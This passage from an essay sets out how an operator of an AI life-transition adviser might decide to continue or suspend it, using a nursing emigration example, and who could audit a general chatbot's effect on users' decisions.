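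#### Effective paths are down from 2.9 to 2.5: continue

Among younger nurses, more moved abroad and fewer left nursing. The effective number of paths fell by 14%, past the 10% limit, so the decision depends on ratings. In this example, the operator continues for two reasons. Nurses offered the adviser rate their lives 0.3 higher three years later, counting only those who never saw a predicted number. And although only 10% now leave nursing, that still produces about 200 reports a year among the 2,000 nurses offered access.

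It would also repeat the count, treating each city as a separate path. If nearly everyone is going to Toronto, it should consider spreading people across destinations before Toronto rents rise. If the ratings had stayed flat, it would have replaced the ranked list with an unranked one.

#### Which thresholds are judgement calls

Only the limit of 1 for b comes from mathematics, and requiring the whole interval to lie below it is still a choice. The other limits depend on how much harm the operator will risk to get more evidence. They should be stricter where people may lose the option by waiting. A 47-year-old nurse can perhaps still emigrate at 50, after the operator has discovered its mistake, but a 41-year-old woman whom an adviser discouraged from having a child may not get another chance. For that decision, I would suspend at a 10% fall, not 25%. The operator should set these limits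 with other people, including some who considered the transition and decided against it.

#### Who could audit a general chatbot

The company behind a general chatbot has the conversations but doesn't know who emigrated, which a national register may record. A university, a statistics office or a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could link the two sources with people's consent, and could randomly offer some people a subscription or a reminder to use the chatbot.

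The tool that Cheng and colleagues built shows how to do this without giving researchers access to private chats. People downloaded their ChatGPT or Claude history and uploaded it for automatic labelling, then shared only the labels with the researchers. A version for life transitions could label whether someone had asked about emigrating and what kind of answer they got, and the auditor could check a register three years later to see whether they had emigrated.

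The main obstacle would be recruitment. Of the 932 people who started the researchers' survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. Detecting a rise in uptake from 20% to 23% takes about 5,800 people in total, so at the survey's completion rate the auditor would have to approach more than 100,000. A statistics office could do that, but few universities could. Until someone does, a chatbot company can remove predicted ratings and verdicts from its answers about life transitions without knowing what its users went on to do.
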